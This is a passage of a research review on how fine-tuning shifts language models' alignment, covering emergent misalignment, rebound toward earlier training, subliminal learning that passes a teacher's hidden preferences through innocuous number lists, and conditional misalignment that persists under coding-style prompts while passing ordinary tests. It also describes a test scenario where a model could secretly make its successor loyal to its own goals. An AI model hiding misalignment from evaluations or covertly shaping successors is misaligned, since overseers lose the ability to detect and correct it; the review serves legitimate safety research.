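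Earlier experiments collected by Springer and colleagues contradict the null model. Fine-tuning on standard instruction data sharply reduced refusals in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo within five training steps. Datasets that looked alike had very different effects on safety. The paper also cites a finding that removing a particular 3 percent of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3 percent made almost no difference. That finding is weaker evidence against the null model, which already allows a few directions to matter far more than the rest.

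Their explanation is that training curves into the sensitive directions even when it starts out at right angles to them. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g + ½ t² H g

The first term describes a straight path, and the second describes how it bends. If g avoids the sensitive directions but Hg does not, movement into them grows with t². The resulting loss of alignment grows with the square of that movement, and so with t⁴. Early in training, doubling the training time would multiply the loss of alignment by 16, which could look like a sudden collapse.

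Springer and colleagues tested part of this on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated which weight directions mattered for safe answers, then scored how much of each fine-tune's weight change lay along them. After full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored about as high as openly harmful data, and most harmless datasets scored much lower. The score did not pick out one set of 100 harmless instructions that damages safety, and it did not clearly track harmfulness in LoRA-trained models. Calculating the bend itself required too much computation, so the t⁴ law is still a deduction from assumed conditions.

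### Not random, but not necessarily toward the base model

The theory can explain why safety is lost quickly, but even if it is entirely right, it doesn't predict whether the model moves back toward the base model. In its approximation, the loss of alignment depends on the square of the movement, so a step toward the base model and an equal step directly away from it reduce alignment by the same amount.

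Other measurements confirm that fine-tuning is structured. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) finds that the largest direction in a fine-tuning update holds 6.6 times as large a share of the total squared size as the largest direction in pure noise. A crude count of the directions used can miss this and make the update look like noise, since the update scores 97 percent of the maximum and noise scores 99.6 percent. Nadaf compared first training steps and found that a step on either insecure code or harmless chat had a cosine of about 0.02 with the direction that favours misaligned answers, thousands of times the roughly 0.000003 for a random step. Insecure code with the link between request and answer scrambled scored highest, at 0.032.

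A more direct test compares fine-tuning with the path back to the base model. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine between harmful updates to Llama-2-7B and the direction from the base model to the aligned one. An update pointing straight back to the base model would score −1. The average was 0.0006, whether the fine-tuning used 10 harmful examples or 500. The paper reports 0.0085 for random directions and concludes that harmful updates are even closer to perpendicular than random ones. That comparison is hard to interpret, because random directions would give 0.0085 in about 9,000 dimensions, not in the model's 7 billion. Still, an average so close to zero does not suggest a return. The paper also found that the model stayed safe over a much longer distance along the alignment direction than along the harmful one.

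Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found more overlap. In five Llama and Qwen models, they compared the main directions of harmful fine-tuning, fine-tuning on mathematics, and post-training run in reverse. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but in the aligned models the strongest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and mathematics. Their measure ignores sign, so reversed and ordinary post-training get the same score. It detects directions in which many kinds of training easily change a model, and a model could move along them toward its base or away from it.

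A model's behaviour could still return to an earlier state, because very different weights can produce similar answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited models' weights to change a behaviour, then fine-tuned the edited models. Fine-tuning restored the original behaviour without reversing the edit to the weights. In six runs where the edit had removed a direction from the weights entirely, the relevant part of the fine-tuning update had an average cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the change that would have restored that direction.

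### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

Behavioural tests can show whether the direction of drift varies as much as the arbitrary version predicts. Domingues and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark, EMERGE, from 3,202 questions about eight kinds of misbehaviour. For each fine-tuned model, they leave out questions on the same subject as its training data. They report the rise in each behaviour as a fraction of the largest rise possible. If the starting model deceives in 60 percent of its answers and the fine-tuned model in 80 percent, the shift is 0.5.

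The benchmark covers 104 combinations of model and dataset. 1,317 pairs of these combinations had identical misalignment rates on the eight questions from the original insecure-code experiment. The median pair still differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, four times the difference from resampling the questions. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

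These varied changes still follow a pattern. Deception rose in every model, though by almost nothing in one, and was the largest shift for nine of the thirteen datasets. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose least. In the published averages for the six most affected models, the cosine similarities between the models' eight-part profiles range from 0.83 to 0.99, well above the 0.68 expected from unrelated changes that can only make things worse. On average, models from different companies drift in similar directions.

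Those averages pool thirteen datasets, so they hide the differences between datasets that the selection view would predict. The shared direction of drift might also be toward the base models, but the benchmark doesn't include their scores. Because the benchmark tests for eight familiar kinds of misbehaviour, it is unlikely to detect new values. The results are therefore evidence against arbitrary drift, but they provide little evidence about whether drift produces new values.

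### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

Subliminal learning is better evidence for arbitrary drift. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says cat. Nobody could guess the teacher's preference from reading the lists. The result is also hard to explain as a return to pretraining priors, because a return should move the student the same way whether the teacher loves cats or eagles.

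Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate widths of LoRA's thin matrices and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves raised the share of answers mentioning wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. The share was only 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training.

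Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small model. They also tested an explanation from Cloud and colleagues' original study, that the teacher and student must start from the same initial weights. They counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column covers only those students.

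| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

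Transfer does not require shared initial weights, but it is far stronger between copies of the same model. The large Pythia effects often required long training that also made the students worse at predicting text, so effects in practice may be smaller.

All of these students were base models with no post-training to lose, so acquiring a teacher's favourite animal moved them away from their pretraining prior. A pull toward that prior can't explain the change. Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect and OLMo students kept 5 to 36 percent.

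A student model doesn't always acquire exactly its teacher's preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 animals, cities or colours to prefer, then measured how much the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers rose. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer's probability rose more than that of the teacher's preferred answer. For example, data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of green more than that of emerald. These gains clustered among similar traits in all 30 experimental conditions.

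Two studies from November 2026 extend the effect to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher hated the trait, for both traits tested, owls and the colour crimson. Students of owl-hating teachers never named the owl as their favourite, although the probability they gave it rose. This is hard to reconcile with a simple selection account, in which numbers written by an owl hater should be evidence of an owl hater. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a teacher with a visual preference, such as for pandas, produced numerical labels for an unrelated task. The student acquired part of the preference, and more training data could increase how much it acquired. It also picked up some of the teacher's wording.

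Someone who knows the teacher can therefore largely predict subliminal drift, even though it looks arbitrary from the data alone. The drift isn't new in the required sense. In the usual experiment, a prompt makes the teacher love cats, so prompting could already produce the same disposition in the starting model.

### Damage to the model's characters

Evidence for new values has to come from a fine-tuned model whose behaviour prompts can't reproduce in either earlier model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* comes closest, because it tests whether fine-tuning damages the whole range of characters a model can play. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models on insecure or secure code. Each version then played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In each role, it rated its agreement with 30 moral items from 0 to 5,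 answering every item ten times.

| Measure | Starting model | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: moral ratings of 0 or 5 | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| GPT-4o: lowest or highest rating on a personality questionnaire | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4o: cases where repeated moral ratings differed by 4 or 5 points, out of 3,000 | 0 | 2 | 109 |
| Four families: average divergence from the starting models' ratings (bits) | 0.19 | 0.57 | 2.03 |
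| Four families: average loss of consistency within a character | – | 60% | 75% |

The insecure models gave cruder and less stable answers without a general loss of ability. None of the four lost a statistically detectable amount of accuracy on a broad knowledge test, and all three versions of GPT-4o answered 300 simple table-lookup questions perfectly. The average ratings of different characters moved 70 percent farther apart, which is consistent with a collapse because pushing ratings to the ends of the scale would have that effect.

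Much of the instability also appeared after fine-tuning on secure code, so that part does not depend on harmful content. The sampling method may exaggerate the changes. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1, which raises each answer's probability to the tenth power before rescaling. If a model gives a rating of 4 a probability of 0.30 and a rating of 5 a probability of 0.25, it will give a 4 about six times as often as a 5. Swapping those two probabilities reverses the ratio, so a modest change in the model's probabilities can produce a large change in its ratings.

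The most relevant evidence for new values is a comparison with role-play. When the starting models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. Most of the insecure models, answering as themselves, rated nearly all moral concerns highly, including those two. The toxic characters therefore can't account for the new profile. But the researchers tried only the obvious prompts, and some other character might account for it, such as a zealot who considers everything a grave moral matter.

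Internal measurements provide some support for damage. In one Qwen model, the researchers recorded activations for 1,000 character descriptions and estimated the effective number of directions along which the characters differed. At the final layer, this number was 10.5 percent lower in the insecure version than in the starting model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the secure version's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap between the insecure and secure versions was only half a percentage point.

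Coarser and less stable characters look like damage, because a return to pretraining priors should restore the wide range of characters a pretrained-only model can play. But the paper uses "base" for the starting model, and no pretrained-only model answered its questionnaires. Such a model might also answer erratically when asked to rate a moral statement in character, in which case some of the lost consistency would be movement toward pretraining.

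## Whether the pull is toward pretraining or away from the latest training

Even when a fine-tuned model clearly moves back toward its base model, the cause is uncertain. Pretraining may pull the model back, as Ji and colleagues argue, or the latest training may be easy to undo, whatever came before it. Their rebound experiments can't separate these explanations, because they trained a base model in one direction and then in the opposite one. The state before the latest training was the base model, so undoing that training and returning to pretraining would both produce the base model. Only their comparison of TinyLlama checkpoints helps test whether pretraining is the cause, and later checkpoints may just be easier to disturb.

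Both explanations predict that a finished assistant will lose some of its post-training the first time someone fine-tunes it. Their predictions differ when someone fine-tunes it again. Suppose one firm fine-tunes the assistant on bad data and a second firm trains the result on harmless transcripts. The second round should move the model toward the base model if the pull is toward pretraining, but it should restore the original assistant's behavior if the latest training is easy to undo.

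### Driving force and rebound force

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong derive a fast rebound without assuming anything about pretraining. Their alignment score S is the probability that a model gives an aligned answer to a prompt from a given set. "Aligned" can mean safe, cheerful or anything else a judge can recognise. They calculate how one small step of fine-tuning changes S.

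In the simplest case, every answer is one token long. Let π⁺ be the probability of an aligned answer and π⁻ = 1 − π⁺ the probability of a non-aligned one. Let π̃⁺ be the probabilities of the individual answers given that the answer is aligned, π̃⁻ the same for non-aligned answers, and p the frequencies of the answers in the fine-tuning data. With learning rate η, one step changes the score by approximately

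ΔS = η π⁺π⁻ [(π̃⁺ − π̃⁻)·p − π⁺Σ(π̃⁺)² + π⁻Σ(π̃⁻)²]

The first term in the brackets, the driving force, is positive when the data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned ones. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current answers.

Both forces come from the ordinary learning rule. A training step raises an answer's raw score in proportion to its frequency in the data, which produces the driving force, and lowers it in proportion to the probability the model already gives it, which produces the rebound force. The scores of the model's most probable answers therefore fall the most, unless those answers keep appearing in the data.

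The sums of squared probabilities measure how concentrated the model's answers are. Two equally likely answers give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and ten give 0.1. A model might, for example, answer safely 90 percent of the time and spread its unsafe answers evenly over ten possibilities.

| Safe answers | Aligned sum of squares | Rebound force |
|---|---|---|
| Two, equally likely | 0.5 | −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.44 |
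| Ten, equally likely | 0.1 | −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08 |

The rebound force is 5.5 times as strong for the model with only two safe answers. The formula can also give a force toward safety. This force is +0.44 for a model that answers unsafely 90 percent of the time, with two unsafe answers and ten safe ones.

The formula has no term for pretraining, so pretraining can matter only through the model's current answers and through the kernel, which describes how much training on one piece of text changes the model's predictions about another. The version above uses the identity kernel, under which training on one answer doesn't change the raw scores of any others. The general theorem allows any kernel and adds up the effects over all the tokens in longer answers.

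The rebound force does not pull toward the base model either. It vanishes when π⁺Σ(π̃⁺)² equals π⁻Σ(π̃⁻)². With ten answers of each kind, this happens when half the answers are safe. With two safe answers and ten unsafe ones, it happens when about 17 percent are safe. Neither point depends on the base model's share of safe answers. The rebound force is also only half of the learning signal, and the driving force always acts with it. If someone trained the narrow model on its own answers, the driving force would be +0.44 and would cancel the rebound exactly.

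The factor π⁺π⁻ complicates the idea that the most strongly aligned models are the least stable. If the model with two safe answers is safe 99 percent of the time instead of 90, its rebound force grows slightly, to −0.49, but the factor falls from 0.09 to about 0.01, so the rebound lowers its score only about an eighth as fast.

### Rebound from good and bad states

Huang and colleagues tested these ideas on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base. They fine-tuned each base model on Alpaca to follow instructions. They then trained all its weights on one kind of data, followed by the opposite kind. In the safety task, safe answers written by another Qwen model came first, followed by unsafe answers from BeaverTails. They left Qwen3-8B-Base out of this task because it already showed signs of safety training. In the emergent misalignment task, bad advice came first and good advice second.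 A third task used positive and negative film reviews, in both orders.

Scores returned quickly to their baseline in the second stage, however long the first had lasted. Misaligned models recovered after a few steps of training on good advice, much as safe models lost their safety after training on unsafe answers. This supports the earlier evidence that rebound is not biased toward bad behaviour. Like the original rebound experiments, these results do not show whether the pull is toward pretraining or away from the latest training, because the second stage both used data opposite to the first and brought the models back close to their base model.

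The team's experiment on narrow data is more informative, because it compares models with the same pretraining. They prepared four sets of safe answers to the same dangerous prompts. The narrowest set repeated "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The next drew on ten stock refusals, and the third used safe answers written by Qwen3-8B. For the most varied set, Qwen rewrote those answers in ten styles, including witty and poetic ones. The team trained copies of Llama and Gemma on one set each, then on either unsafe answers or ordinary Alpaca instructions.

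Models that learned narrower answers reached lower safety scores in the first stage. In the second stage, they lost safety faster than other models that started from the same score. The pattern held even with Alpaca, which does not teach unsafe answers. All four versions of each model had the same amount of pretraining, so that amount can't explain the differences.

But Alpaca was not neutral for these models, because a model that has learned to answer everything with one refusal will probably refuse harmless requests too, and training on Alpaca directly teaches it to stop refusing them. Alpaca was also the warm-up data, so the second stage repeated the training that had produced the baseline. The safety test also used the same prompts as the safety training, so its scores are weak evidence of how well safety held up on new requests.

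### Faster relearning

Huang and colleagues then added a third stage, in which they trained the models on the first stage's data again. They started it once the reversal had brought the score within half a percentage point of the baseline, or three points in the misalignment task. Models that had trained longer in the first stage relearned faster in the third. The team found this effect, which they call rehearsal priming, in the safety, misalignment and film-review tasks. A model that had really returned to its earlier state should have relearned at its original speed.

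The single-token formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses 10 percent of the time, with two equally likely refusals, and spreads its other answers evenly over ten possibilities. The training data contain only one of the refusals, "I'm sorry". After the first stage and its reversal, the model again refuses 10 percent of the time, but "I'm sorry" now makes up 95 percent of its refusals. When the model is trained on the same data again, the driving force is 0.95, compared with 0.5 the first time. Adding the rebound force gives totals of 0.95 and 0.54, so relearning starts about 1.8 times as fast from the same score.

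Such traces could explain why the reversed models still assigned a higher probability to the first stage's data than the untouched models did. The table shows the log probability per token in one run with Gemma, where higher values mean a better fit.

| First-stage data | Baseline | After 128 steps, then reversal | After 1,024 steps, then reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable film reviews | −3.000 | −2.893 | −2.874 |
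| Safe BeaverTails answers | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.041 |
| Bad advice | −2.318 | −2.080 | −2.131 |

These figures probably overstate the trace. For the film reviews, 85 percent of the gain was present after the shortest first stage, and much of it may come from learning what film reviews look like. Unfavourable reviews also teach that, but the comparison includes no model trained only on them. The further gain from a longer first stage is better evidence, but it is small for film reviews and inconsistent for bad advice.

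The theory covers small steps of supervised fine-tuning on limited data. It assumes that the relative structure of the kernel stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, an assumption that would not hold during pretraining. Huang and colleagues did not measure the two forces, because the quantities that define them are too large to compute for a real language model. They describe their experiments as consistent with the theory but not a direct test of it.

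### Starting from a finished assistant

When an experiment starts from a finished assistant, the state before the latest training is that assistant, not the base model. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which resisted every harmful request in their test. Fine-tuning it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score from 100 percent to zero. Fine-tuning it on ten more, which paired harmful requests with the original model's refusals, raised the score to about 99 percent. This moved the model back toward the original assistant and presumably away from the base model, since base models refuse little. But the second set of examples trained it to refuse as the original did, so the result shows only that the damage was easy to reverse.

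Recoveries during unrelated training are better evidence. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence, its accuracy on a task sometimes fell to zero and then recovered during later training. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) reports a similar recovery in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images. Training it to count objects lowered its average score on tasks outside the training sequence from 0.76 to 0.63, and then training it on medical images raised the score to 0.74. A similar recovery followed when the next task was recognising bird species.

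These recoveries favour the idea that the latest training is easy to undo, because the models regained abilities they had as finished assistants. However, the next task may only have restored a way of answering that the counting task had disrupted. The recoveries also involve only skills, so they don't show whether values recover in the same way.

Zheng and colleagues argue that much apparent forgetting affects how a model applies its knowledge but leaves the knowledge intact. They trained a new model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 others. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps. They then retrained it on half of the old questions, and it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. The same method still restored accuracy to 96 percent at the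 end of the new training.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long such hidden knowledge lasts. In one setup, they pretrained small networks on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in six ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The networks soon stopped producing the other three expansions, but lost the ability to interpret them in a prompt only after orders of magnitude more training. A bilingual model fine-tuned on one of its languages showed a similar delay.

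Reducing the learning rate tenfold made the behaviour take about ten times as long to disappear and the underlying representation about a hundred times as long. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss of the representation to random noise that accumulates in the weight updates. Continued fine-tuning moved the networks' internal representations further from their pretrained form, which counts against a general pull toward pretraining. Keeping them in place required an explicit penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights.

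Repeated reversals suggest that more than the order of training matters. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) misaligned and realigned Llama 3.1 five times. Over the rounds, the model became progressively less unsafe after misalignment and more unsafe after realignment, so the swings between the two shrank. If the latest training simply replaced what came before, the swings should have stayed the same size. Rehearsal priming would suggest that each swing goes at least as far as the last. However, the experiment used a preference-training method, which the theory of driving and rebound forces does not yet cover.

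*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a different asymmetry. When narrowly misaligned students learned from an aligned teacher, their misalignment fell almost to their starting model's level, but students that learned from a misaligned teacher picked up only part of its misalignment. The paper suggests extensive earlier safety training as one possible reason. If so, the pull can be toward earlier post-training rather than pretraining. But the aligned teacher was the starting model, so its answers directly trained the students to behave as it did.

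### Answer length and apparent recovery

Some fast recoveries may have little to do with values. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also ran the reverse sequence. The risky advice quickly produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and 40 examples of safe advice removed most of the effect. The model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

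Answer length largely explains this near-instant recovery, which looked like a strong pull back to the starting model. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the realigned model, which had seemed to resist further misalignment, could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

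The same problem could affect other rebound experiments. In Huang and colleagues' safety task, the safe answers came from a Qwen model and the unsafe ones from an older dataset, so the two stages differed in style as well as safety. Format can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues significantly reduced misalignment by presenting the same content as a coding task.

A single score can also make recovery look more complete than it is. When Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, its main misalignment score recovered within 35 steps, but some other measures of bad behaviour took much longer. Length is a less likely explanation here, since both rounds of training used code.

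### Misalignment that survives in some contexts

A model can also recover in most conversations but only partly in others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good answers to ordinary requests. The resulting model seemed aligned until a prompt resembled a coding task. When instructed in a system prompt to format its answers as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

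Although 0.41 percent is low, the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. They are hard to explain as a return to pretraining, because the Qwen base model that Zhang and colleagues tested was almost harmless in a coding template, though GPT-4o's base model might behave differently. Training on insecure code seems to have left a tendency to give misaligned answers, which later training mostly removed from ordinary conversations but not from contexts resembling the code.

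Huang and colleagues' kernel may explain this. Training on one prompt changes a model's answers to similar prompts more than its answers to dissimilar ones. Training on good answers to everyday requests might therefore have less effect on answers to requests that look like code. If so, later training would undo earlier training most thoroughly in the contexts it covers.

The order of the training data matters a great deal. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code and the good answers into a single dataset, GPT-4o gave 22.3 percent misaligned answers under the coding prompt, even though only a fifth of the examples were insecure code. Putting the good answers last reduced the rate to 0.41 percent. An explanation based on the latest training can account for this effect, but Ji and colleagues' theorem can't, because it treats all the data as one pool.

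The same researchers found hidden misalignment in a control model, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for educational purposes. The model had passed earlier tests and seemed aligned on the standard questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. They also describe a reinforcement-learning experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training removed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model carried out tasks.

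### A three-stage test

To separate the two explanations, researchers could align a base model, misalign it, and then train it on neutral data. The model should move toward its aligned state if the latest training is easy to undo, or toward its base state if the pull is toward pretraining. The misaligning data must do more than reverse the alignment, or the misaligned model may already be too close to the base model for any further movement toward it to be measured.

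The invented scores below show what to look for.

| Model | Refusal | Flattery | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Aligned model | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Misaligned model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Misaligned model, halfway back to aligned | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Misaligned model, halfway back to base | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

Hostility falls whether the model moves toward its aligned state or toward the base model, so a researcher who measured only hostility would see a recovery in both cases. Refusal distinguishes the two, because it rises as the model approaches its aligned state and falls as it approaches the base model. Many tests of emergent misalignment have the same limitation as the hostility measure, since the aligned model and the base model may both give few malicious answers.

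Neutral data will be hard to find. Alpaca's answers sound like an assistant and may pull the model toward its aligned state, while raw web text resembles pretraining data and may pull it toward the base model. Researchers should try several unrelated datasets with answers of similar length. If the model moves toward the same state each time, the choice of dataset probably doesn't determine that state. They should also train the aligned model on the same data as a control, because Bach and colleagues found that training on harmless instructions alone can weaken refusals. The tests should include prompts that resemble the misaligning data, because misalignment may persist on those prompts.

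The closest existing experiment is a variant of Dubiński and colleagues' study that trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on Alpaca instead of the good answers. The results were similar, with misalignment largely gone from answers to ordinary questions but still present under the coding prompt. But OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base model, so outside researchers can't tell which earlier state the recovered model resembles more. An open model with published pretraining checkpoints would allow that comparison. Researchers could also vary the amounts of pretraining and alignment training separately, to see which one changes the state the model moves toward during the neutral stage.

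## Whether changing the pretraining data changes where drift leads

Another way to test for a pull toward the pretraining prior is to change the pretraining data and keep all later training the same. If fine-tuning drift returns models to that prior, a model pretrained on better data should drift toward better behavior. Each version needs its own pretraining run, so researchers have tried this only on small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

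A difference between the derivatives does not by itself show a return to pretraining priors, because the effect of the pretraining data may have persisted through post-training and made the finished assistant better or worse from the start.

### Documents about AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining*, from January 2026, tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model acts when told that it is an AI. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary text. For another, a keyword filter removed the roughly 9 percent of documents that discussed AI. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. In versions that took less compute, the synthetic documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens at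 the end.

All the models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. Each test scenario offered two actions. In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action when told they were AIs.

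| Pretraining data | Base model (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| AI documents removed | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Bad-AI documents at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Good-AI documents throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Good-AI documents at the end | 0.9 | 14.4 |

The good-AI documents lowered the base model's score by 35.5 points, and 28.6 points of that benefit remained after post-training. The benefit was about as large on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

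The model pretrained throughout on text about bad AI systems was a worse base model than the one pretrained on ordinary text, but it was better aligned after post-training. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They could train each version only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

The model pretrained on ordinary text is little help in detecting a return to the base model, because post-training barely changed its misalignment score. The models trained on synthetic documents at the end of pretraining are more useful. If their scores returned to those of their base models, one would rise from 47.5 percent toward 73.5, and the other would fall from 14.4 toward 0.9. Fine-tuning would then make the second model better aligned, which would be hard to explain as general damage.

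To test whether further training would bring back the base model's behavior, the researchers fine-tuned their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The scores stayed close to their post-training levels whatever the pretraining data, and the researchers report no sign of elasticity. But the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in both pretraining and post-training, and the Python exercises came from the same collection as the post-training data. Training on such familiar material may not have changed the models much. The result counts against the idea that any further training brings the base model back, but it can't show where drift leads if the models hardly drifted.

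The researchers fine-tuned the four main versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four drifted into emergent misalignment, and none consistently resisted it better than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the version previously trained on text about good AI systems recommended "absolute censorship" to a would-be ruler of the world.

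The fine-tuned models also chose the misaligned action in the two-choice scenarios much more often. For the model pretrained on good-AI documents, this increase can't be a return to the base model's behavior, because the base model chose that action slightly less often than the post-trained version did.

One possible reason the synthetic documents gave no protection is that their effect was narrow. They dealt with deception, power-seeking and similar risks, and barely changed the base models' scores on a test of five broad personality traits. A model may learn that AI systems don't resist being shut down without learning anything about how those systems give financial advice.

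### Safety training during pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed much more of the data in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web documents from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite those scoring 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains it to a child. They turned the most harmful documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, then turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages so that the finished model could avoid continuations likely to produce the tag. The resulting SafeLM models have 1.7 billion parameters.

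Every model then received the same instruction and safety training, after which almost all harmful requests failed. Differences between the models appeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests after mathematics training (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten documents | 33.6 |
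| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 |

The full method, including the warning tags, reduced the rate to 8.4 percent. Introducing the tags only during instruction training left it at about 30 percent.

These results look like a return to pretraining priors, but they don't establish one. Before any post-training, the ordinary base model completed 44 percent of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11 percent. Post-training brought both rates close to zero, and mathematics training then raised them to 38.8 and 8.4 percent, each fairly near its starting point. But the base-model percentages aren't on the same scale as the later ones, because the base models had to complete harmful text while the later tests used direct requests. Maini and colleagues also measured only harmful compliance, and one trait isn't enough to tell whether a model moved back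 toward its starting point or in some other direction.

The poor result for the safest web text also fits the return view, because clean data doesn't guarantee a good prior. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that a base model trained only on safe text was itself the least safe of the four they compared. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful material if it has never seen any.

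*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated another reason in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A model could learn from its training text that drug B leads to heart failure, which counted as ordinary safety information. It could also learn to name a drug that produces a given harmless effect, such as lower blood pressure, but naming a drug that produces a given harmful effect was forbidden. The researchers removed every example of this from pretraining and taught the model to refuse such requests. After harmless fine-tuning, attacks still got forbidden answers 43.2 percent of the time. The model had combined the two permitted kinds of knowledge into answers that its pretraining data never contained.

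Removing all mention of harmful effects brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. Li and colleagues also tried keeping the information and inserting a short safety judgement after each passage, which reduced the rate to 2.2 percent without hurting accuracy. The model's post-training used the same kind of judgements, so it may have contributed to this result.

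The effect of safety data does not depend only on its amount. Sam and colleagues introduced the SafeLM data at the start of pretraining, after 20 percent of it, or after 60 percent. With ordinary text generation, the model given the data after 20 percent was the safest after mathematics training, although the model given it from the start had seen more. When the researchers used the warning tags to guide generation, introducing the data from the start worked best.

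### Passing the robustness to other models

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could acquire SafeLM's robustness without safety pretraining of its own. They used on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions on text the student generated. The students generated responses to prompts from the SafeLM pretraining data, and training moved their probabilities for each next token toward SafeLM's. The students also trained on ordinary instruction and safety data.

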